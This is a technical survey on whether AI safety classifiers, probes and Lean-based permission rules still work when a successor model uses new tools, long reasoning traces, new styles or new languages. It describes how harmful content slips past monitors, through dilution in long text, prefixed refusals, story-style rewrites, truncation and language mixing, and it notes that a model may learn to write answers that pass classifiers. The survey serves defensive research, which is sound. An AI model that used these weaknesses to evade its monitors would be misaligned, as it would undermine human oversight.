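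LeanGuard checks permission directly, using rules that Sankar and colleagues write in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. For the refund, separate rules could require that the order belongs to the customer, that the customer confirmed this exact call, and that the same refund hasn't already started. LeanGuard denies the call if the evidence for any rule is missing. It would therefore distinguish all five situations in the refund example, as long as the shop's records are correct and every call passes through the check.

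The team wrote 45 rules for the 43 tools in a benchmark of retail, airline and telecom support. Agents made at least 33 forbidden changes without the rules and none with them, as the design guarantees. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when the system explained its denials, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Rules can stop only the violations they are written to cover, and these rules covered only the parts of each policy that software can enforce. With the rules in place, a language model that judged the agents against the full written policies still found violations in 6.5% of episodes, compared with 9.7% without them, though the judge could also make mistakes.

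Strict permissions can also keep an agent from completing most harmless tasks. On a second benchmark, DTap, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%. But it also cut the success rate on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the agents had permission only to read data and many of the tasks required changing it. A developer could grant more permissions, but would have to decide which ones.

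If a successor uses the same tools, the old rules still apply, because they don't depend on the model's activations or writing style. A new tool needs a new rule but no labelled trajectories. Writing rules can still take a lot of work, and for DTap the team had to review descriptions of 199 tools. Rules are hardest to write for a tool such as a command line, where one call can do almost anything. LeanGuard could not determine the effects of general shell commands, so it blocked them. A successor that acts mostly through a command line will still need a classifier.

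A developer could add the records of ownership and confirmation to the classifier's input instead of writing rules. The classifier would probably need retraining to use them, because ordinary chat data contains few examples in which such a record changes the verdict.

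## Long reasoning traces and long contexts

A successor model can give the classifier much more text without using any new medium or tool. It may write a long reasoning trace before each answer, or accept far longer prompts than the old model did. Agents' trajectories are often long too. A text classifier can read this text up to its input limit, but most were trained on short questions and answers. *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that traces could exceed 3,000 tokens, while the answers in ordinary benchmarks stayed below about 500.

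### Whether the trace needs checking

A developer should first ask who can read the trace. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model describes ways to conceal it in its trace, then refuses in its final answer. If the user can read the trace, they get the advice despite the refusal, and a classifier that reads only the answer will miss that advice. If the trace stays hidden, the user receives only a refusal, and blocking the exchange would achieve nothing.

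In 2025, Li and colleagues wrote that almost all developers of reasoning models showed the traces to users. Anyone who runs a downloadable model can also read its traces. When a developer makes hidden traces visible, the classifier therefore has to check them too, even if the answers stay the same. A developer may also monitor hidden traces, as OpenAI does to catch misaligned behaviour in GPT-6 Astra.

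### How classifiers do on traces

A model often mentions a harm in its reasoning trace because it is deciding whether to refuse. The trace may also contain two lines of dangerous instructions among a hundred harmless ones, or end with a safe conclusion that leads the classifier to label the whole trace safe despite those lines. Training data made up of finished answers contains few examples of these patterns.

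Wu and colleagues measured how much harder traces are to judge. They took 1,993 prompts, 57% of them unsafe, from real chatbot conversations and a collection of harmful requests and attacks. They gave each prompt to Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B, and a version of each model edited to suppress refusals. After removing items that lacked a trace or an answer, they had 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and answer. About 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers were unsafe.

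Eighteen classifiers judged the prompt alone, the prompt with the trace, and the prompt with the answer. The table gives F1 scores for some of them. The last row gives the approximate score of a classifier that flags everything.

| Classifier | Prompt | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.864 | 0.596 | 0.699 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.731 | 0.631 | 0.660 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.665 | 0.507 | 0.629 |
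| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.884 | 0.757 | 0.836 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.861 |
| Average of all 18 | 0.758 | 0.663 | 0.705 |
| Flagging everything | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

F1 was higher on prompts than on traces partly because a larger share of the prompts was unsafe, which raises F1. Answers are a fairer comparison for traces. On average, F1 was about 4 points lower on traces than on answers, and barely higher than it would be if every trace were flagged.

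Moving from prompts to traces hurt some classifiers far more than others. WildGuard did well on prompts but fell below the flag-everything score on traces, while YuFeng-XGuard lost only 4 points. Alibaba built both YuFeng-XGuard and Qwen3Guard from Qwen3-8B, and their scores were almost identical on prompts but 8.5 points apart on traces. YuFeng-XGuard had more than twice as many training examples, which may have helped, though the examples differed in other ways too. A good score on prompts evidently doesn't predict a good score on traces.

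Even YuFeng-XGuard missed 13.7% of the unsafe traces and flagged 15.8% of the safe ones. TRACE contains many attacks, so the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower, but a developer would need to measure it before letting the classifier block anything.

For some classifiers, F1 also depended on which model wrote the trace. WildGuard scored 0.557 on traces from the Qwen models and 0.668 on traces from the Gemma models, while ShieldGemma 9B scored 0.627 on Qwen traces and 0.531 on Gemma traces. YuFeng-XGuard's two scores were within 2 points of each other.

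Most of TRACE's labels came from a majority vote of three language models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi K2.5, which each judged every item. People relabelled an item only when none of the models in the majority could support its verdict with an exact quotation. The three models read the prompt, trace and answer together, but the classifiers judged the trace without seeing the answer. A refusal in the answer could therefore have influenced the models' label for the trace. The scores measure agreement with these three large models, so they may favour classifiers trained on similar models' judgements.

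TRACE probably also contains too few very long traces. Wu and colleagues limited each output to 6,000 tokens. A model still reasoning at that limit would have given no answer, which would have removed the item from the benchmark.

A smaller study with human labels also found that traces were harder to moderate than answers. In a pilot for *ReasoningShield*, three safety experts labelled 800 answers and 800 traces from four commercial models, and about half of the samples were unsafe. Li and colleagues report results for six moderation tools on three of those models. F1 was lower on traces in all 18 comparisons, by 0.2 to 35.2 points. For Llama Guard 4 on Grok 3, F1 was 0.447 on answers and 0.293 on traces. Flagging everything would have scored about 0.67, so the tool did poorly even on answers.

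Length can't explain all of these failures. The traces from Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a median length of only 182 tokens, and the tools caught only between 4% and 36% of the unsafe traces that were up to 128 tokens long. Claude often presented harmful details as medical or workplace-safety education. Splitting such a trace into pieces would not help a classifier that misses harm presented this way.

### Training on traces

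Li and colleagues then trained their own classifiers on 7,000 traces from four open models. Three language models labelled the traces, and people settled the cases with no majority. They fine-tuned small Llama models first on about 4,000 traces on which the three language models agreed, then on about 3,000 disputed ones, using pairs of good and bad analyses. They tested the classifiers on 2,200 traces that people had labelled. Some came from the same four open models, and others from four commercial models not in the training data.

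| Classifier | F1, open models | F1, commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.562 | 0.337 |
| WildGuard | 0.676 | 0.621 |
| GPT-4o with Llama Guard 3's instructions | 0.760 | 0.656 |
| GPT-4o with instructions written for traces | 0.878 | 0.802 |
| ReasoningShield 3B | 0.918 | 0.814 |

Training on traces clearly helped, but F1 was 10 points lower on the commercial models. A classifier trained on one model's traces may similarly lose some accuracy on traces from that model's successor.

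The two GPT-4o rows show that much of the improvement is possible without changing any weights. With new instructions to examine each step and an explanation of what to count as harmful, GPT-4o's F1 on commercial models rose by 15 points, almost to the level of the trained classifier. The test also counted "potentially harmful" traces, which hint at a method without giving usable details, as unsafe, so some of Llama Guard 4's low score may reflect a narrower definition of harm. A developer whose classifier follows written instructions should try new ones before paying for labels.

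### Finding the harmful step

Developers have a reason to find the exact step where harm begins in a visible trace, because the system could stop the trace there. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels 56,931 sentences from 1,018 of the harmful or partly harmful traces in ReasoningShield's training data. Its 16 labels describe what each sentence does, such as acknowledging a risk, inventing an innocent motive for the user, or supplying harmful technical details.

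The same words can require different labels depending on the surrounding text. "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" is a real warning if the model then refuses, but a disclaimer attached to harmful help if the model goes on to give the instructions. A classifier that reads one sentence at a time can't distinguish the two cases, and even one that has read everything so far may need the next sentence to do so.

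With all 16 labels, the best existing model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a macro-F1 of 0.56, and a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached 0.64. Linear probes scored between 0.46 and 0.50, but above 0.85 when Kakkar and colleagues merged the labels into harmful and safe. A filter that only needs to block harmful sentences can use this easier two-way distinction. However, the benchmark has no wholly harmless traces, so it can't show how often such a filter would interrupt a model that was reasoning toward a refusal.

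Watching for early warning signs would not help much. In about 70% of the traces that reached harmful instructions, the five sentences before them contained neither a safety concern nor an excuse for complying, so the classifier usually has to recognise the harmful sentence itself. The percentage is approximate because Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled most of the data, guided by 691 sentences that people had labelled.

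### When validation misleads

A developer who does train on traces also needs to test on traces from the successor model. PAN, a series of text-analysis competitions, included a task on trace safety. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of PAN 2026*, planned to take the training data from existing collections and add traces from the latest models to the test set. This setup is similar to applying an old classifier to a new model.

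Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a small multilingual language model, for this task. Its macro-F1 was 0.834 on validation data similar to its training data but 0.448 on the test set, slightly worse than random guessing between two equal-sized groups. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies scored lower on the validation data (0.793) but higher on the test set (0.500), so choosing between them by validation score would have picked the one with the lower test score.

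The test traces were much shorter than the training traces, averaging about 5 steps and 424 characters compared with 40 to 56 steps and 8,000 to 12,000 characters. They were also in more than 15 languages, while the training traces were in one, so the result can't show how much of the drop came from length.

Condrey did better with two simpler checks. A language model judged whether the user's request was harmful, and the system searched the trace for a refusal using more than 100 text patterns in 22 languages. It marked a trace unsafe if the request was harmful and it found no refusal. This scored 0.640, and combining it with other language-model judgements raised the score to 0.660. The best team in the competition reached 0.75. The method can't detect harmful details that come before a refusal, as in the mace example.

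### Text that the classifier never reads

Every text classifier has an input limit, and some software silently cuts off whatever exceeds it. The classifier still returns a normal-looking score, based only on the part it received.

*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) studies a filter that compares each input with 100 stored examples. The filter uses a language model's activations and a small text encoder that reads only the first 256 tokens. In a test of whether answers were consistent with a document, the document came first, so the encoder never reached the question or the answer on inputs longer than 1,000 tokens. Its AUROC on these inputs was at or slightly below chance. It did little better on short inputs, so truncation wasn't its only problem.

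Truncation hurt performance much less when the task was to recognise harmful prompts, because the harmful topic usually ran through the whole prompt. On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, the encoder's AUROC was 0.81 in one set of tests and 0.76 in another.

Cutting off the end of a reasoning trace is riskier than cutting off the start. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) reports that probes detected harm better as they read more of the trace, and that the scores near the end were the most informative. Before keeping an old classifier, a developer should count how many of the new model's traces exceed the classifier's input limit and check which end the software cuts off.

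### Harm diluted by harmless text

A classifier can also fail when the whole text fits. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed short harmful texts inside harmless Wikipedia passages and varied the total length. They tested 15 classifiers, counting the strict and loose settings of some models separately. Recall fell by 50 percentage points on average between 256 and 32,768 words. These are six of the results:

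| Classifier | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86% | 14% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 26% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 9% | 7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 88% | 80% | 33% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 83% | 70% | 32% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 84% | 81% | 69% |

YuFeng-XGuard did best on TRACE's reasoning traces but lost most of its recall here, so a classifier can handle the style of a trace well and still fail on very long text. WildGuard collapsed partly because, at the greatest length, the software could not read about 40% of its outputs as verdicts.

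To separate length from dilution, Chen, Wu and Hu also filled the space with copies of the harmful text. Recall then fell from 85% to 68%, whereas with harmless filler it fell from 76% to 25%. Most of the loss therefore came from the shrinking share of harmful text. A language model classifies text by giving each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. As the filler grew, the total weight on the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5, and the classifier's score for "unsafe" fell relative to its score for "safe".

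Tests that use Wikipedia filler probably overstate the problem for reasoning traces, because a trace about a harmful request usually stays on the subject. Real traces can still be long enough to cause errors. When Li and colleagues forced models to extend their traces to about 10,000 tokens, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.281, while ReasoningShield, which checks a trace step by step, had 0.897.

### Checking one piece at a time

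A developer can counter dilution without retraining by splitting the text into pieces, running the classifier on each, and flagging the whole text if the classifier flags any piece. Li and colleagues tried this on 200 traces split into 100-token pieces. Llama Guard 4's F1 rose from 0.507 to 0.767 and WildGuard's from 0.639 to 0.853, though ReasoningShield still did better, at 0.925. Chen, Wu and Hu based the size of the pieces on the length of the text. The average F1 of six classifiers rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on one set of long replies and from 0.54 to 0.76 on another.

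Ronchetti found that a similar repair works for a filter that reads activations. On long prompts, that part of the filter had an average AUROC of 0.554 when all the stored examples were short. Adding a separate set of longer examples raised it to 0.722, and scoring the activations at every 256th token as well raised it to 0.828.

Splitting has two costs besides the extra computation. A piece may lack the context needed to interpret it, like the sentence about prosecution. And each additional check is another chance of a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags a share f of harmless pieces, and its errors on different pieces are independent, then the chance that it flags a harmless text of n pieces at least once is

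P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

In *SentGuard* (2026), checking an answer while the model wrote it took 16 calls to the classifier. If a reasoning trace were checked in pieces of 100 tokens, a trace of 3,000 tokens would take 30 calls and one of 10,000 tokens would take 100.

| Checks per text | Harmless texts flagged if f = 1% | Value of f needed to flag only 1% of harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
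| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 16 | 15% | 0.063% |
| 30 | 26% | 0.034% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.010% |

If the old model's traces filled 30 pieces and the successor's fill 100, the share of harmless traces flagged would rise from 26% to 63%, even though the classifier is just as accurate on each piece. Errors within one text tend to occur together, because the same topic or phrase can trigger several of them. The true shares would therefore be lower, though still at least 1%, the rate for a single piece.

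The fix is to take the highest piece score in each of the successor's harmless traces and reset the threshold so that only 1% of those traces reach it. Recall on individual harmful pieces will fall, but the classifier has more than one chance to catch a trace that contains several. If it catches half of harmful pieces and its errors are independent, it will catch 87.5% of traces that contain three.

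The published gains from splitting don't show how many false alarms it would cause on ordinary traffic. F1 does take false alarms into account, but about 58% of the items in the main test by Chen, Wu and Hu were harmful, a far larger share than in ordinary traffic.

Some classifiers score each token as the model writes it, which avoids rereading the text. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one such classifier. In nearly 86% of unsafe answers, its first flag fell in the sentence that people had marked. When the output included reasoning, it detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. The two figures measure different things, but the report says that reasoning was significantly harder because it is informal and unstructured.

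### Longer inputs and Gemini's probes

Probes have the same tradeoff between missing diluted harm and accumulating false alarms, because they have to combine many token scores into one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied this at Google DeepMind with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and set the thresholds on other short prompts. They tested the probes on much longer prompts, made by adding code to short ones. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

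| How the probe combines token scores | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long | Harmless flagged, short | Harmless flagged, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest scores (20 scoring heads) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over 10 neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
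| Weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

A made-up example reproduces the first row. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 10, and every other token scores 0. The average score is 1 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but about 0.001 in a prompt of 900,000. Using the highest score avoids this because it is 10 in both prompts, but then a few misleading tokens anywhere in 900,000 harmless ones can cause a false alarm.

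The probe in the fourth row reduces both problems. It takes a weighted average over every run of 10 neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average, so a short harmful passage still counts in full, while a single odd token counts for less. Kramár and colleagues trained it only on short prompts. Its false-positive rate was still almost twice as high on long prompts as on short ones, so a developer should also check the threshold on long harmless prompts.

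Changing only how a trained probe combines its scores can also help, but it may replace one kind of error with another. When linear probes used the highest value of a running average instead of the plain average, they missed only 1.7% of the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of the long harmless prompts.

Language models that read the prompt as text can also miss more attacks when the attacks are long. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 11% of the short attacks and 55% of the long ones, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% of the short ones and 6% of the long ones.

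Training on long prompts worked about as well as the redesigned probe but cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory. A developer who expects the next model to accept longer inputs could avoid most of that cost by choosing a probe that doesn't average over the whole prompt. The study tested only prompts, so the developer would still have to measure how the probe performs on reasoning traces.

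## New writing styles and languages

A successor model may write differently even if its answers are as short and safe as before. It might apologise less, drop numbered lists, or offer something useful where the old model only refused. This covariate shift can cause errors if the classifier learned to treat the old model's habits as signs of harm or safety.

### Apologies and lists as shortcuts

Classifiers can easily learn such signs because of how developers collect training data. They often take safe answers to harmful requests from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and unsafe answers from models without it. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) examines WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard. It contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "harmless". A classifier trained on these data can score well by treating an apology as proof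 of safety. If most of the unsafe examples are step-by-step instructions, a classifier could similarly learn to treat a numbered list as a sign of harm.

Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's messages in secret. Here are a harmless answer and a harmful one, each in an old and a new style:

| Answer | Old style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | "Doing this in secret may be illegal. You could instead: 1. Say what worries you. 2. Ask for a calm talk." |
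| Harmful | "Sure, here are the steps: 1. … 2. …" | "I'm sorry you're going through this. People usually begin by …" |

A crude classifier might add a point for a numbered list, subtract one for the word "sorry", and flag any answer that scores 1 or more. It would classify both old answers correctly. In the new style, the harmless answer scores 1 and the harmful one scores −1, so the classifier would get both wrong. Recalibration can't fix this, because the harmless answer now scores higher than the harmful one. A real classifier also uses the content of the answer, so a new style would normally make it less accurate without reversing its classifications.

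To measure the effect of apologies, Feng and colleagues added a short refusal to harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. They tried three refusals and counted the answers that a classifier had caught without a refusal but missed with at least one of the three. For comparison, they did the same with three sentences that weren't refusals.

| Classifier | Newly missed with a refusal added | Newly missed with another sentence added |
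|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The refusals hardly affected the two Nemotron classifiers. Their training data come from Aegis2, whose developers added 5,200 safe answers that explain a danger, suggest an alternative or steer the conversation elsewhere. These classifiers also differ from the others in other ways, but the result fits the idea that more varied safe examples prevent the shortcut. Size also seems to matter, as the figure was 6.4% for Llama Guard 3 8B and 18.1% for its one-billion-parameter version.

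Models sometimes refuse and then partly comply. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested models under attack and reports 259 answers out of 5,000 in which one judge found harm and another found a refusal. If a successor did this more often than the old model, a classifier with the shortcut would miss more harmful answers.

Feng and colleagues also tested a repair that takes fewer resources than ordinary retraining. They used 300 cases in which a refusal had changed the verdict, along with some ordinary examples, to find the parts of each classifier that produced the error, and then switched those parts off. Across seven classifiers, the average share of newly missed answers fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while F1 on unaltered answers fell only from 0.753 to 0.750. The developer needs access to the classifier's weights to make this repair.

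General language models can make the same mistake, which matters to a developer who uses one to label a successor's answers. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) asked 11 models to choose the safer of two answers, which were identical except that one began with an apology. On a scale from −100 to 100, where positive scores favour the apology and 0 means no preference, GPT-4 Turbo scored 97, Command R −49 and Command R Plus −2. The effect was much smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models, with an apology shifting the win rate by at most 15 points. These models are now old, but the study's warning about validation still applies: the judges that agreed most with people were not necessarily the least affected by apologies.

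### The same answer in another style

For *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues changed the style of whole answers. They had Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, rewrite each of 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from an existing test set as a bullet list, a formal news item and a story, with instructions to keep the meaning and keywords. People labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels, and agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each classifier missed.

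| Classifier | Original | Bullet list | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

Each answer counts for 2 percentage points here, so WildGuard's rise from 2% to 12% means five more misses. The HarmBench classifier's 24-point rise is much harder to attribute to chance. Bullet lists made almost no difference, so the evidence that these classifiers depend on lists is weaker than the evidence that some of them depend on apologies.

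Part of the drop in performance on the story style may come from a shift in scores, which recalibration could correct. WildGuard missed five more harmful answers but raised three fewer false alarms, and its accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy fell more, from 83% to 75%. Few successor models will answer in the style of a novel. The news style is closer to what a developer might see after an update, and only the HarmBench classifier did clearly worse on it.

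### Classifiers trained on human text

The change in style is larger when a classifier trained on people's writing has to judge a model's. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, studied this with a small self-harm classifier at IBM. They trained it on Reddit posts, using a forum about suicide for the harmful examples and a forum for teenagers for the harmless ones. On similar posts it had an F1 of 0.97. The paper counts five experiments without numbering them, and they appear to be these:

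1. They ran the classifier on 20,000 labelled entries from logs of prompts and model replies. It caught only 36% of the harmful entries.
2. They had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. The share of harmful posts that the classifier missed rose from 4.0% to 30.2%, while the false-positive rate stayed close to 2%.
3. They compared the meaning of each post with that of its paraphrase, using a numerical similarity score. More than 98% of the pairs scored above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum.
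4. They retrained the classifier with a third class, made up of harmless log entries that the first version had flagged.
5. They retrained it with only two classes, the harmful Reddit posts and those harmless log entries.

The paraphrases are meant to separate style from topic, since the logs also cover subjects, such as programming, that the Reddit posts didn't. But some of the rise in misses may come from content lost in paraphrasing. In one of the paper's examples, the paraphrase leaves out most of a long post. The study also didn't have people relabel the paraphrases, which Eiras and colleagues did.

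Both kinds of retraining worked on the logs:

| Training data | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts only | 36.0% | 30.2% | 0.33 |
| Reddit posts and log entries, three classes | 93.3% | 82.2% | 0.87 |
| Harmful Reddit posts and log entries, two classes | 95.5% | 75.2% | 0.84 |

(The paper prints 16.42% for the first F1, but its own precision and recall give 32.8%.)

The percentages imply that only about 89 of the 20,000 entries were harmful. The first classifier caught 32 of them with 74 false alarms, while the three-class version caught 83 with 18 false alarms. The fall in false alarms makes sense, because the new training examples were harmless entries that had caused such alarms. The rise in recall is harder to explain, since the developers added no harmful log entries. The paper also doesn't say whether any test entries were in the new training data.

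A developer replacing one language model with another will usually face a smaller change than a new writing style or language. Collecting the old classifier's false alarms on the new model's text is still a way to find training examples with little labelling work, because people have to label only the flagged items. It won't find harmful answers the classifier misses.

### From refusals to partial answers

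A successor may also replace some refusals with safe, limited help. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) distinguishes direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, partial compliance and full compliance. It defines partial compliance as a seemingly cooperative answer that is deliberately vague or incomplete. *0%, 45%, or 99%* uses the same term for answers that refuse and then give some of the harmful content. A classifier therefore has to judge whether the content provided is harmful, because the form of an answer doesn't determine the right label.

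The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contains an unusually relevant comparison, although its purpose was to improve the guarded model. Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B in two ways. One version received a reward only for answers that Qwen3Guard judged safe, and learned to refuse almost everything. The other also lost reward for refusing and gained it for being helpful. The team then had WildGuard and a much larger general model, Qwen3-235B, judge the answers to a set of mostly harmful prompts. These are the results without reasoning traces:

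| Guarded model | Answers that refused | Not safe, according to WildGuard | Not safe, according to Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 12.9% | 35.3% | 52.5% |
| Trained for safety only | 96.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Trained for safety and helpfulness | 5.3% | 1.9% | 13.5% |

The two judges gave almost the same results for the model that refused. On the model that was both safer and more helpful, Qwen3-235B labeled seven times as many answers unsafe as WildGuard did, compared with one and a half times as many on the original model, so WildGuard may have missed most of the harm in the new kind of answer. But Qwen3-235B could be wrong or apply a stricter definition, and no human checked the difference. The training may also have taught the model to write answers that safety classifiers tend to pass, since Qwen3Guard supplied part of the reward.

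False alarms on harmless partial answers need a different test, and *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to providing one. For each harmful request in its answer set, it includes a safe answer that begins by engaging with the request and then redirects the user without explicitly refusing. It also pairs 1,000 unsafe answers with safe rewrites by GPT-5 that keep the same length, tone, structure and level of detail. A classifier that depends on apologies or formatting should do badly on these pairs. However, Qwen3-8B wrote the unsafe answers, so a classifier might still pick up differences between the two models' writing.

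Qwen3Guard also labels whether an answer is a refusal. On WildGuard's test set, its 8-billion-parameter version found 98.6% of the refusals, but about 17% of the answers it labeled as refusals weren't. A developer shouldn't use this label to let answers through, especially if the successor often mixes refusal with help.

### New languages

A successor that writes in more languages can cause three different problems:

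- The classifier's base model (the language model from which its developer built it) barely knows the new language. The classifier then can't reliably tell what the text means.
- The base model knows the language, but the classifier's training data contained few or no harmful examples in it. The classifier has to apply what it learned about harm in other languages.
- The text mixes languages or uses a dialect, so it may look unfamiliar even if the classifier knows the standard languages involved.

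A developer can't tell from a list of supported languages which problem to expect. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but 13 languages make up 94% of its training data. For most of the others, it must rely mainly on its base model, Qwen3.

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, introduced a classifier for 17 languages and a test set of 29,000 prompts with replies. GPT-4o translated the test set from WildGuard's English one. The Qwen team ran several classifiers on the replies, with these F1 scores:

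| Classifier | English | French | Russian | Chinese | Arabic | Eight other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.745 | 0.718 | 0.715 | 0.708 | 0.444 | 0.588 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.697 | 0.671 | 0.692 | 0.628 | 0.626 | 0.654 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.664 | 0.554 | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.468 | 0.522 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.772 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 0.784 | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.766 | 0.772 | 0.770 |

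WildGuard was trained to identify harm using English examples. It lost only 3 to 4 points in French, Russian and Chinese, but 30 in Arabic. A developer adding French to an English service might be able to keep the existing classifier, while one adding Arabic would need to replace or retrain it.

Llama Guard 3 performs only slightly better in languages it officially supports than in others. *PL-Guard* (2025) lists the supported languages as English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. The model's average F1 was 0.669 in French, Italian and Spanish, and 0.649 in five unsupported languages (Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Russian). Llama Guard 4 scored about 12 points lower in the same three supported languages than in English.

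When a classifier screens prompts, the threshold can matter as much as the language. Qwen3Guard marks some items as controversial, which its strict setting counts as unsafe and its loose setting counts as safe. On RTP-LX, a test of toxic prompts, moving from strict to loose cut the 8-billion-parameter version's F1 from 0.921 to 0.748 in English and from 0.839 to 0.439 across 30 less common languages. The classifier apparently detects many harmful prompts in those languages with less confidence, so a threshold chosen on English text could let too many through.

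Languages with little text online are harder still. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two classifiers' labels with human labels on answers to 50 harmful prompts in each of four languages. Qwen Guard agreed with the human labels on 100% of the Korean answers, 86% of the Bengali and Telugu ones, and 70% of the Swahili ones. People labelled the Bengali, Telugu and Swahili answers from Korean translations, so translation errors may have lowered those scores. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of models it tested scored highest in English.

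A new language can cause either misses or false alarms. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that, among classifiers that check agents, open models with 17 to 30 billion parameters tended to block too much in other languages, while the ones that blocked too little all had fewer than 10 billion. Classifiers built specifically for agents were the most sensitive to language, mainly on long instructions that list several tasks. The paper links the problem to comparing text from different sources. For example, deciding whether an English tool call matches a Swahili request is harder than judging the request alone.

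Kumar and colleagues tested classifiers on a set of harmful prompts in English and on a mixed version that switches between languages. On the mixed version, PolyGuard's F1 fell from 0.941 to 0.886, and MD-Judge, an older classifier, fell from 0.912 to 0.500. Llama Guard 3 stayed at 0.80. On a second dataset, all three did better on mixed text than on fully translated text, perhaps because some English words remained. These tests don't cover dialects. Zhao and colleagues warn that machine translation can lose local expressions, so scores on translated tests may overstate how well classifiers handle what people and models actually write.

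### Translating first or retraining

A developer can avoid changing the classifier by translating each text into English first. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from Meta, tested this on toxic comments that people had written in 17 languages. It compared the best combination of translator and English classifier with the best classifier that read the original text.

- Where the available classifiers had been trained on other kinds of data, translating first gave a higher AUROC in 13 of 16 languages.
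- Where a classifier had been trained on matching data, translating first won in only 3 of 7.

Translation is therefore a good substitute for a poorly matched classifier, but usually not for a well-matched one. The researchers chose the best combination separately for each language, which a developer without labels couldn't do. With one fixed classifier for both approaches, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

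The benefit was greatest in languages with plenty of online text and good translators, where a multilingual classifier often already works. Translation is improving. In *M-GATE* (2026), average scores for languages with little text rose from 0.33 to 0.51 across successive models, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. But *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that only Gemini 3 Flash remained clearly usable on a group of African and South American languages, scoring 75.4 compared with 43.7 for the next-best model.

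A translation model with safety training may also refuse to translate harmful text. If the system passes that refusal to the classifier as the translation, the classifier evaluates a harmless apology instead of the harmful text. In the Meta study, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on translation examples reduced refusals in every language and raised AUROC in 11 of 17, though accuracy fell in some languages with little text. A developer should at least detect such refusals and send the original text to another check.

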